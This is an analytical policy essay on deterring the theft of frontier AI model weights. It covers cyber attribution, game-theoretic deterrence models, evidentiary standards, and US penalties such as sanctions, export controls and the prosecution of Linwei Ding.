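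Governments have often disclosed little of the evidence behind their accusations. In October 2016 American agencies announced that they were confident the Russian government was behind the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that the statement gave no evidence. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* finds that claims based on secret intelligence leave persistent questions about how the government reached its conclusion. Those questions would be even more pressing after a theft of model weights, because the accused government could say that America was inventing a crime to hold back a competitor.

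Rid and Buchanan think agencies are too cautious about publishing details, which make an accusation more credible, let outside experts improve on it, and help other possible victims defend themselves. Exposure can also disrupt the intruders. The people behind Careto dismantled their operation within an hour after a report on it was published. The Chinese unit that Mandiant exposed stopped for 41 days and was less active than usual for months. After a weight theft, though, the thief can close the operation with little loss because it already has the file.

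Security companies can help by publishing evidence that doesn't come from spies. But their reports are also advertisements, as Lin notes, and authoritarian governments may assume that the companies speak for the US government. An independent international body might be more persuasive, and RAND has outlined one.

### How much proof is enough

How sure the accuser must be depends on what it wants to do. American prosecutors can bring charges if they have probable cause, a fairly low standard. To convict, they must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, in public, with evidence that the defence can challenge. In the example above, neither 68% nor 84% would be enough. A foreign officer who stays in their own country will probably never be tried, so an indictment can work as a detailed public accusation that the government doesn't have to prove. In a civil suit, the developer would only have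 to show its claim is more likely true than not, so 68% would be enough.

Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may not receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. To add a company, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign-policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. They could therefore list a laboratory that seems likely to use stolen weights, even if they cannot prove that it took any. If a company challenges blocking sanctions, which freeze its assets, the government can show classified evidence to the judge alone. This protects intelligence sources but leaves the company unable to answer the evidence.

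No judge weighs the evidence for a covert response, such as a cyberattack on the servers that hold the stolen copy. Leaders rely on intelligence assessments, which come with high, moderate or low confidence. According to the guidelines that Lin quotes, even high confidence means only that the information is good enough for a solid judgement, which may still be wrong. Lin thinks the working standard is whether a decision is reasonable given everything known, and adds that leaders often have to act on moderate or low confidence. Lin also cites the lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias, who suggests that grave charges against a state require fully conclusive evidence, but finds that the standards actually used in disputes between states are also rather lax.

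The result is somewhat perverse. A hacker on trial gets the most protection against error, while a covert attack requires the least proof, even though it may do more damage and no outsider can review it. A regime that sets its penalties in advance could partly correct this by also setting the confidence each penalty requires. It might let officials refuse export licences on moderate confidence, because they can reverse a refusal later, but require high confidence based on several independent sources before anyone attacks a foreign server.

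## Whether the threat deters when the thief may not be identified

Someone deciding whether to steal a model's weights can compare what the theft is likely to bring with what it is likely to cost. The expected gain is sV, the chance of success (s) times the value of the weights to the thief (V). The operation itself costs c. The thief also risks a penalty, L, but suffers it only if the developer detects the attempt (with probability d), investigators then attribute it to the right party (a), and the victim's government then responds (r). An attempt pays if

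sV > c + d·a·r·L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are worth $2 billion to the thief, and the operation costs $50 million and has a 50% chance of success. The developer detects 60% of attempts, investigators identify the thief in half of those cases, and the government punishes the thief in half of the cases they solve, so the thief faces a 15% chance of punishment. The expected gain of $1 billion exceeds the cost of the operation by $950 million, so the penalty has to be more than about $6.3 billion to make the attempt unprofitable on average. Each improvement in the table below adds to the ones above it.

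| Improvement | Chance of success | Chance of punishment | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | $6.3 billion |
| Security halves the thief's chance of success | 25% | 15% | $3 billion |
| The developer detects 90% of attempts | 25% | 22.5% | $2 billion |
| The government responds in 90% of solved cases | 25% | 40.5% | $1.1 billion |

Security standards therefore lower the penalty a government has to threaten. The imperfect security that Karnofsky recommends in his 2023 essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, would do so by reducing s and raising d.

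The thief acts on its own estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong. A developer that secretly installs better alarms will catch more thieves but won't deter any until they learn about the alarms. Uncertainty can also help the defender. The political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that an attacker can deny involvement but never knows how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. Defenders can try to exploit this by advertising their strength. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender whose claims about its ability to retaliate cannot be checked, and finds that such claims deter attackers in some circumstances.

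The numbers in the formula also affect one another. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that large operations are easier to attribute than small ones. They need more people, machines and time, which gives attackers more chances to make a mistake, and a victim who has lost something valuable will spend more to find out who took it. According to *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017), he concluded that deterrence works for high-value targets, while defence is a wiser investment for lower-value ones.

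Frontier weights are a high-value target, but stealing them takes a large operation only if the developer guards them well. An engineer who keeps a copy on a laptop could walk out with it, without needing a team of hackers who might make mistakes. Lindsay's argument is therefore another reason for strict standards, which force a thief into the kind of operation that investigators can trace. Strict standards also make theft more expensive. An operation at the top of RAND's scale can cost up to $1 billion, twice the expected gain of $500 million in the later rows of the table, so a thief who had to pay the full amount, instead of reusing existing tools, would be deterred even without a penalty.

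### Hiding behind another suspect

The formula considers one thief at a time, but investigators usually have several suspects. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, work out what happens then. Their model has several possible attackers and one defender, and it proceeds as follows:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. It knows how much it would gain, and decides whether to go ahead.
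2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the attack, such as the target, the servers and the style of the code. The signal may be wrong in three ways: the defender may miss an attack, see one that never happened, or suspect the wrong attacker.
3. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. It benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one.

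In the model, punishing anyone brings the defender a benefit y, but punishing an innocent party also reduces its payoff by 1. The defender retaliates when y is greater than 1 − β, where β is the probability it assigns to the suspect's guilt. If y is 0.25, the defender gains 0.25 by punishing a guilty suspect and loses 0.75 by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure. In the last section's example, given the tool found on the developer's servers, country A was 84% likely to be guilty, but only 68% likely if country B might be imitating A. A defender with a 75% threshold would punish A in the first case but not in the second.

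Punishing innocent countries is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence, because a potential thief weighs its gain against how much stealing would raise its chance of punishment. A country that might be punished even when nobody has stolen anything has less reason not to steal. If false alarms gave the thief in the first row of the table a 5% chance of punishment for doing nothing, stealing would add only ten percentage points to its risk, and the penalty would have to exceed $9.5 billion, instead of $6.3 billion, to deter it.

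The model's main result is that one aggressive attacker emboldens all the others. Suppose A and B attempt thefts equally often, and a clue appears in 80% of B's thefts and 20% of A's. When investigators find the clue, B is 80% likely to be guilty, and the defender punishes it. If A doubles its attempts, the same clue makes B only 67% likely to be guilty, which is too low for the defender to punish it. B then has a reason to steal more, although its thefts leave the same evidence as before.

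This doesn't spiral endlessly, because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. If B doubled its attempts too, the clue would again make it 80% likely to be guilty. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always leads to a single outcome, unlike many models of crime waves, in which the same town can end up with either a lot of crime or very little.

A government that concentrates on its most notorious rival therefore makes attacking less risky for everyone else. Wolitzky told MIT News that if America's first instinct after every attack is to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. Their attacks then make Russia and China less suspect. Baliga and colleagues recommend directing extra threats at the attackers that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones. An attacker may be easy to deter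 because its work is easy to recognise or because a slightly larger penalty would change its mind.

The real cases cited fit the theory but don't test it. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, and other Russian hackers have used Iranian tools. Attackers evidently do hide behind notorious suspects. The theory also predicts that Russia would attack more often because North Korea was already under suspicion, and it is much harder to tell whether that happened.

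A country that steals model weights may find it somewhat harder to hide among other suspects, because few countries have enough chips to make full use of a stolen frontier model. But a country without those chips could still steal weights to sell or trade, and a defender that had ruled it out would fail to identify it as the thief.

### When better detection weakens the threat

In the formula, a higher chance of detection always reduces the penalty needed. With several suspects, it can raise the penalty needed if the defender detects more attacks but can't tell who carried them out. In an invented example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran has to be more than 75% sure before it retaliates.

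At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go undetected, look Israeli or look unmistakably Saudi. Iran retaliates against whichever country an attack seems to come from, which restrains both countries. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses half.

Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now 62% likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops responding to such attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity because it no longer expects retaliation. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls from 76% to 62%, and Iran stops responding to those as well. Both countries now attack whenever they can and Iran never retaliates, even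 though it misses fewer attacks than before.

More precise evidence can also backfire. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An alarm that points to a North Korean server without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to act on it. In the paper's example, the United States retaliates after a third of such alarms instead of two thirds, and North Korea uses a third of its opportunities to attack instead of a quarter. A developer that watermarks its weights could have the same problem, since investigators who expect to find the mark may clear a thief who has removed it.

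These are examples of what can happen, and the paper also identifies improvements that always strengthen deterrence, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is clear. The model assumes that the defender suffers the full loss from any attack, whether or not it notices, so it leaves out the most obvious benefit of detection. A developer that spots a theft after the first hundred gigabytes can cut the connection and keep the rest from being stolen. Developers should therefore keep their alarms on, but it would be wise to spend money on identifying intruders as well as noticing them, and regulators could ask for both.

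### Whether the victim will respond at all

Governments often do nothing even when they know who is guilty, whereas Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knew for certain would always want to retaliate. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to it during a dispute over a detained fishing-boat captain. Edwards and colleagues argue that silence was rational in both cases, because neither country had a good response and complaining without acting makes the victim look weak.

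Their model, the "blame game", has one victim and one attacker, which may or may not be vulnerable to blame. A vulnerable attacker loses something if the victim blames it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would damage the attacker's standing. The victim may or may not know which kind of attacker it faces. If it knows the attacker is vulnerable, it always assigns blame. If it knows the attacker isn't, it assigns blame only when keeping quiet would do it more harm, for example because of a public outcry.

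A victim that doesn't know has to estimate the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. It should assign blame if this probability exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

where C is the cost of a fruitless accusation, n the cost of silence, and g the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker. If C is 10, n is 2 and g is 6, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure. If angry voters raise the cost of silence from 2 to 6, 25% is enough. The public mood can therefore affect retaliation as much as the evidence does, which should worry anyone who wants the response to a theft to depend on who committed it.

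In the model, attackers that are not vulnerable to retaliation always attack, even when attribution improves. This follows partly from the assumption that attacking costs nothing. If an attack costs money, security can deter even a thief that cannot be punished. For example, if the weights are worth $2 billion and the operation costs $50 million, the attacker should expect to lose money when the chance of success is below 2.5%. Security that strong is hard to achieve, but it is the only deterrent available against an isolated state with little left to lose.

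Edwards and colleagues also conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its ability to attribute attacks, which seems too strong. In their own model, a vulnerable attacker that stands to gain 2 and lose 8 will not attack if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the victim knows enough to blame it. Better attribution should raise that estimate, as long as the attacker knows about the improvement.

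Several features of model weight theft make a response less likely. Retaliation won't bring the file back. It may provoke the thief's government into retaliating, and it may require the victim's government to reveal secret sources. The direct victim is also a company, and Edwards and colleagues note that the US government has historically been reluctant to take responsibility for protecting commercial networks. Responding in kind may be impossible, because a country that needs to steal a frontier model probably has no comparable model worth stealing.

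Delay also makes a response less likely. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that the time and certainty required for attribution discourage states from relying on punishment. A year after a theft, other disputes and negotiations will compete for officials' attention, and they may see little point in a confrontation over a model the developer has already replaced.

A government still has some reasons to follow through. Retaliation can disrupt the thief's use of the model, satisfy a demand for revenge, and show the next thief that the threat is real. The last reason is probably the strongest for a government that expects to protect many more models, but it would face the drawbacks of retaliating immediately and benefit only later.

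Harsher penalties don't solve this problem, and may make it worse. In the formula, a 10% chance of a $20 billion penalty is equal to a 50% chance of a $4 billion one. If the larger penalty is so dangerous to impose that everyone expects the government to back down, the smaller one deters better.

### Features of weights that change the calculation

The value of stolen weights depends on what the thief already has. A laboratory whose models are a few months behind gains those months, while one that is years behind gains far more if it has the chips and skills to use the model. Having to rebuild the scaffolding lowers V further, at least for thieves without much experience of frontier AI.

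V could be enormous for a state that believes AI will decide which countries are powerful and fears that it is falling behind. If such a state valued the weights at $100 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $111 billion, using the figures from the third row of the table. Few measures short of war do that much damage, and a government that expected to lose its independence might accept even that risk. To lower the required penalty to $2 billion, the developer would have to reduce the thief's chance of success from 25% to 0.5%. Protection against the most determined states therefore has to come almost entirely from security, and punishment helps mainly against states with less at stake.

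Weights lose value as newer models appear, which makes thieves easier to deter. If weights worth $2 billion when finished lose half their value every six months, they are worth $500 million a year later. On the same figures, a developer that can delay a theft by a year reduces the penalty needed from $2 billion to about $330 million. The weights may lose value more slowly for a thief that can train them further or use them at once for its own research, because the results of that research will remain useful after the model is obsolete. A thief with lasting access to a developer's network could also take the next model.

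A theft cannot be undone, and a thief needs to succeed only once. With a 25% chance of success each time, four attempts give the thief a 68% chance of getting the weights at least once. Each attempt uses resources and risks punishment, so repeated attempts aren't worthwhile if a single one isn't. But if one attempt is worthwhile, trying again after it fails usually is too. The developer also has to deter every possible thief. If each of five capable states is 90% likely not to try, there is still a 41% chance that at least one will.

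These odds make deterring weight theft more like deterring a nuclear attack than deterring ordinary crime. Nye observes that the United States has aimed to prevent nuclear attacks completely, whereas it tries to deter crime but succeeds only imperfectly, and he thinks most conduct in cyberspace resembles crime. A police force that halves burglary has done well, but halving thefts of the most capable models would achieve much less if a single stolen copy could do the damage that Karnofsky fears.

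A penalty for *using* stolen weights could persuade companies not to buy or deploy them, even if it failed to stop the theft itself, because a thief that sells access to the model is easier to catch than one that keeps it secret. The penalty would do little to limit secret military use.

### Deterrence without punishment

Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four ways to discourage cyberattacks: the threat of punishment, denial by defence, entanglement, and normative taboos. It concludes that the difficulty of identifying an attacker does little to weaken the last three.

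Entanglement means that two countries depend on each other so heavily that an attack by one on the other also hurts the attacker. A state that brought down the American banking system would damage its own trade and investments, even if no one identified it. Copying a model does the thief much less harm, because the developer still has its model and the world economy carries on. A state might hesitate if it believed that a stolen model could escape its control, or that the theft would make both countries race ahead carelessly, but the careless developers who worry Karnofsky most are the least likely to think that way.

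Norms deter by making an act shameful, so that even a successful attacker loses reputation or self-respect. Using nuclear weapons is strongly taboo, but spying is hardly taboo at all, and Nye notes that most serious intrusions are for political, commercial or economic espionage. A government that routinely steals other countries' secrets will find it hard to persuade them that stealing weights is different. It could perhaps persuade them to make an exception for models that help people build biological weapons, since every state has some interest in keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

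Entanglement and norms also depend on the attacker having something to lose. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Safe Cyberspace* (2017), a summary of Nye's article, gives North Korea as an example of a state on which they have little effect, because it has few links to the world economy. They can therefore supplement security against states that trade widely and care about their reputation, but these states also respond best to threats of punishment.

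### Binding the government in advance

A government that doubts its own resolve can commit in advance to retaliating against theft. It might adopt a military doctrine and penalise commanders who ignore it, or pass a law that imposes certain penalties automatically. Karnofsky's retaliation provisions could take either form. A credible commitment raises r in the formula, and the last row of the table shows how much that can help.

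Baliga and colleagues find that commitment makes every attacker less aggressive, but the best commitment does not make retaliation more likely after every sign of an attack. In one example, the defender may receive a strong or a weak sign. Without commitment, it retaliates half the time after either sign. With the best commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong sign and never after the weak one. The threat deters so many attacks that a weak sign is most likely a false alarm, so retaliating would probably punish an innocent party.

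*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an essay by the same three researchers, draws on this to advise the American government to retaliate aggressively when the source of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. The essay opens with a case much like a theft of weights, in which plans for a fighter jet are stolen and the evidence points to China but could be fake. A 2010 proposal by the security experts Richard Clarke and Robert Knake would hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. By the essay's analysis, this proposal goes too far, because a server's location is weak evidence of who was using it.

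In the model, adding a more destructive penalty to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. Officials who are unsure of the evidence will be tempted to use the mild penalty where they would otherwise have used the severe one, and attackers will expect this. The result about severe penalties calls for caution because the model doesn't include the thief's government striking back. The warning about mild penalties is more useful. If a regime allows officials to refuse export licences on moderate confidence, its rules should also state that a refusal doesn't replace the full penalty once confidence is high.

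Automatic penalties have dangers of their own. A third country could turn two rivals against each other by faking the evidence that triggers the penalties, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could trigger them against an innocent suspect. A government might also have to impose a fixed penalty during a military crisis or a negotiation that matters more than the theft. It could avoid this by reserving the right to postpone the penalty at any time, but then it would hardly be committed to imposing it.

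A reasonable compromise is to make retaliation the default. A law could require a set penalty 60 days after investigators reach high confidence about who stole the weights, based on at least two independent kinds of evidence, unless the president gives Congress written reasons for a waiver. The delay would leave time to discover a false flag, and the waiver would let the president avoid a dangerous confrontation. Thieves would soon learn to ignore the law if presidents always granted waivers, but without such a law, a government can let a theft go unpunished without explaining why.

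## The penalties available, and what past use achieved

The United States already has a somewhat similar law. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires the president to name foreign parties that steal important American trade secrets, and either sanction them or give Congress reasons for a waiver. Sanctions under the Act are one of several penalties the government or the developer could impose on someone who steals a model's weights. The table lists these penalties roughly from mild to severe, with speeds estimated from past cases.

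| Penalty | Legal basis | Who decides | Proof needed | Speed | Main cost to the side that imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | None needed | President or agencies | No legal standard | Days to months | May reveal intelligence sources |
| Civil suit | Defend Trade Secrets Act | Developer, then a court | More likely true than not | Weeks for an order to stop, years for damages | Legal fees, and secrets that come out in court |
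| Criminal charges | Economic Espionage Act, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Justice Department, then usually a jury | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Months to charge, years to convict | Evidence becomes public |
| Blocking sanctions | Executive Order 13694, the 2022 Act | Treasury, or the president | A finding by officials, which may rest on secret evidence | Months to years | Lost business and counter-sanctions |
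| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Weeks to months | American suppliers lose sales |
| Loss of access to chips and models | Export Control Reform Act, or a supplier's own terms | Commerce Department, or the supplier | Commerce must find an unacceptable risk, while a supplier sets its own standard | As little as a day | Lost sales, and honest customers may lose access too |
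| Covert cyber operation | Military and intelligence law | President, or officials with delegated authority | Intelligence assessment | Hours to months, depending on existing access | Loss of secret tools, and possible retaliation |

### Accusations and lawsuits

Governments often combine an accusation with stronger measures. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned hackers linked to China. The same day, prosecutors unsealed charges against seven people, the State Department offered a reward for information, and Britain announced matching sanctions, according to NE Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure*. Because spying carries so little shame, an accusation alone probably matters less to the government that ordered a theft than to companies that might otherwise buy the stolen model.

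Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer can sue without waiting for the government. A court can award damages, order the thief to stop using the secret and, in extraordinary cases, have property seized without warning. According to JD Supra, some American trade-secret law also covers conduct abroad if the thief did something in the United States to further the theft. Copying a file from an American data centre would normally count as such an act.

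Collecting the money is harder. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) finds that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves, or those who benefit, are overseas and beyond the reach of American courts. Foreign governments are generally immune from such suits. Lawsuits work better against companies with American sales or property to lose, but are still slow. Motorola Solutions sued the Chinese radio maker Hytera in 2017, won a jury award of $765 million in 2020, and was still defending the award on appeal in 2024.

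The developer's own security also affects its legal position, because information counts as a trade secret only if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. If a developer let engineers keep weights on their laptops, the thief's lawyers could argue that the weights were not a trade secret. A developer that follows security standards can show that it took reasonable measures, which makes the penalties easier to apply.

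### Criminal charges

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The Act also punishes attempts, so a person who tried to steal a model but copied only half of it, or none, could still go to prison.

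The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers breaking into computers, whether or not the intruder takes a trade secret. It works less well against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not "exceed authorized access" by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. An engineer with permission to read the weights who copied them for a competitor might not break this law, though the engineer would probably be guilty of stealing a trade secret. (The Act also prevents developers from taking revenge themselves, because breaking into the thief's server to delete the stolen file would generally be a crime too.)

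A foreign officer who stays at home has little to fear from either law, but some travel. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a GE Aviation engineer whom he thought he had recruited, but who was working with the FBI. Belgium arrested Xu and sent him to America, where a jury convicted him and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. President Biden released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024, about six and a half years after his arrest. A state can therefore shorten its officers' sentences by holding foreigners to trade for them.

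### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding is probably the closest American case to one for stealing weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors showed that he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them into a supercomputer. These chips and software are used to produce a model's weights, but the pages did not cover the weights themselves.

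While still at Google, Ding had dealings with one Chinese technology company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' allegation that he had an intern scan his Google badge while he was in China, so he would seem to be at the office. The same trick could fool a developer that logs badge scans but doesn't compare them with other signs of where people are.

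In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that he had stolen the material to benefit the People's Republic of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme in late 2023, but the relevant period for the charges was May 2022 to April 2023. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended during that period that the Chinese government would benefit.

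Ding's theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The maximum was ten years on each count, but the sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the crime. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

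Google found the thief, prosecutors had the files, and the accused was in California, so this case was about as easy as such a case gets. Even so, more than four years passed between the first upload and the sentence. The case also shows how hard it is to prove in court that a government was behind a theft, even with thousands of pages of evidence about the theft itself. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the government of China. Prosecutors in a weight-theft case would be wise to include the simpler theft charge, which doesn't require proving a foreign government's involvement.

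A year in prison may not deter an engineer who hopes to build a valuable company with what he takes. The sentence for stealing a frontier model could be much longer, because the sentencing guidelines factor in the value of what was stolen. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, received 87 months for selling eight hacking tools to a Russian broker. His case also led to the first sanctions under the 2022 Act.

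### Sanctions for stealing trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act came into force on 5 January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year, naming every foreign person or organisation that he determines has "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to the country's national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The report must also name those who gave the thieves significant support, the organisations they control, and the chief executives and directors of any organisation named.

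For each organisation in the report, the president must choose at least five of 12 sanctions. They include freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List, and banning American investment in it. Individuals automatically lose access to any American property and cannot get visas. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest, but must tell Congress why within 15 days.

Several features make the Act well suited to punishing weight theft. It requires neither a prior conviction nor proof that a foreign government was involved. It penalises using stolen weights as well as stealing them, and "knowingly" includes cases in which someone should have known. A laboratory that bought a frontier model from a stranger at a suspiciously low price therefore could not easily plead ignorance.

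The Act is less suitable in other ways. It applies to theft and does not mention attempts, so it probably doesn't cover failed thefts. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 and his successors have amended, does cover attempts, and the Treasury can use it to freeze a hacker's property. The Act's sanctions are also less automatic than they look, because the president decides whom to name in the report and doesn't have to name a thief within a set time after the theft. The Act expires in January 2030 unless Congress renews it.

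The government first used it on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law. The target was Operation Zero, the Russian broker that had bought the tools from Williams. The U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes the tools as techniques for exploiting software flaws that had no fix. The department also sanctioned the broker's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

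The five sanctions it chose were a freeze on property and bans on large loans, foreign exchange, banking transactions and investment, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). These overlap, since the freeze already stops Americans from doing most of what the four bans prohibit. The sanctions may also have done the broker little harm, because Operation Zero has the Russian government as a customer and Zelenyuk had apparently set up the affiliate partly to get round earlier sanctions on Russian banks.

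In October 2026 the State Department used the Act against five Chinese companies connected with Ding: Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a share of the company, as Associated Press reports in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. It also says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

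Two months earlier, a judge had found too little evidence to connect Ding's theft with the Chinese government, but the Act let officials punish his business network anyway. The Act's speed and reach are useful, but the dispute over whether MiraclePlus invested at all shows that a company can suffer serious harm before anyone outside the government has tested the evidence. The sanctions seem more likely to hurt MiraclePlus than Operation Zero, because an investor with international connections needs foreign banks and partners. MiraclePlus announced the next day that it was seeking to have the sanctions lifted.

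China may respond to such penalties with its own. It promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response to the October sanctions, and its anti-sanctions law allows it to freeze assets, restrict travel and ban business with listed parties. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) finds that China has used the law cautiously so far, mainly against defence companies with no civilian business in China. In July 2026 China also stopped its firms from exporting goods with possible military uses to ten American companies. Morning Star's *China hits back at US sanctions on its tech companies* links that ban to an American measure that kept leading Chinese technology firms out of defence contracts. A chip-maker or cloud company with large sales in China would have more to lose than most of the targets so far, and could press the US government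 not to retaliate over a theft from another company.

### The Entity List

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which parties go on the Entity List. A listed party keeps its property but can lose its suppliers, because Commerce may refuse them the licences they need to supply it. CyberScoop describes a round of listings covering nearly 20 Chinese and Taiwanese organisations, which Commerce said was partly meant to keep China's government from building AI systems for military use.

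The penalty can be severe, as it was for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker. In October 2018 the Commerce Department listed the company, which the American chip-maker Micron had accused of stealing its designs. American engineers stopped servicing the machines in its new factory, and within months its plans for mass production had collapsed. Prosecutors charged the company soon after the listing, but in 2024 a federal judge found it not guilty because the government had not proved its case.

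Jinhua was unusually vulnerable because it depended on American machinery that it could not replace. An AI laboratory that depends on American chips would be similarly vulnerable unless it had a large stock of them or access to Chinese ones. The acquittal doesn't establish that Commerce was wrong to act, since a listing requires much less proof than a conviction. But if the company was innocent, the listing wrecked its business over a crime it did not commit, and the acquittal could not undo the damage.

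### Export controls on weights

Commerce can also control the weights themselves. A company then needs a licence to send them abroad or to give them to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that imposed this control on closed weights, which the developer has not released to the public. Its new control category, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for exempting models whose weights are public, which left most open-source AI development outside it.

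The rule never really took effect. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department's policy since then has been not to enforce it.

A rule of this type mainly affects honest developers, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement, but it would give prosecutors another charge to bring. Wilfully exporting a controlled item without a licence carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret. The prosecutor also doesn't have to show that the file was a trade secret or that a foreign government would benefit. This charge could have helped prosecutors in a case like Ding's if the stolen material had been on the control list.

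On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its export powers on AI models in a way nobody had tried before. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to all foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone the same day (Kahn, 2026).

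According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to a company's warning to officials, unrelated to theft, that users could get round the models' safeguards and gain access to dangerous hacking abilities. Commerce cited its powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies and to require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

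Mayer Brown finds both uses novel. Earlier controls dealt with weights or source code, while the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology and remote access to it as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce may not have it yet. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

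Commerce lifted the controls before any court settled the matter. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

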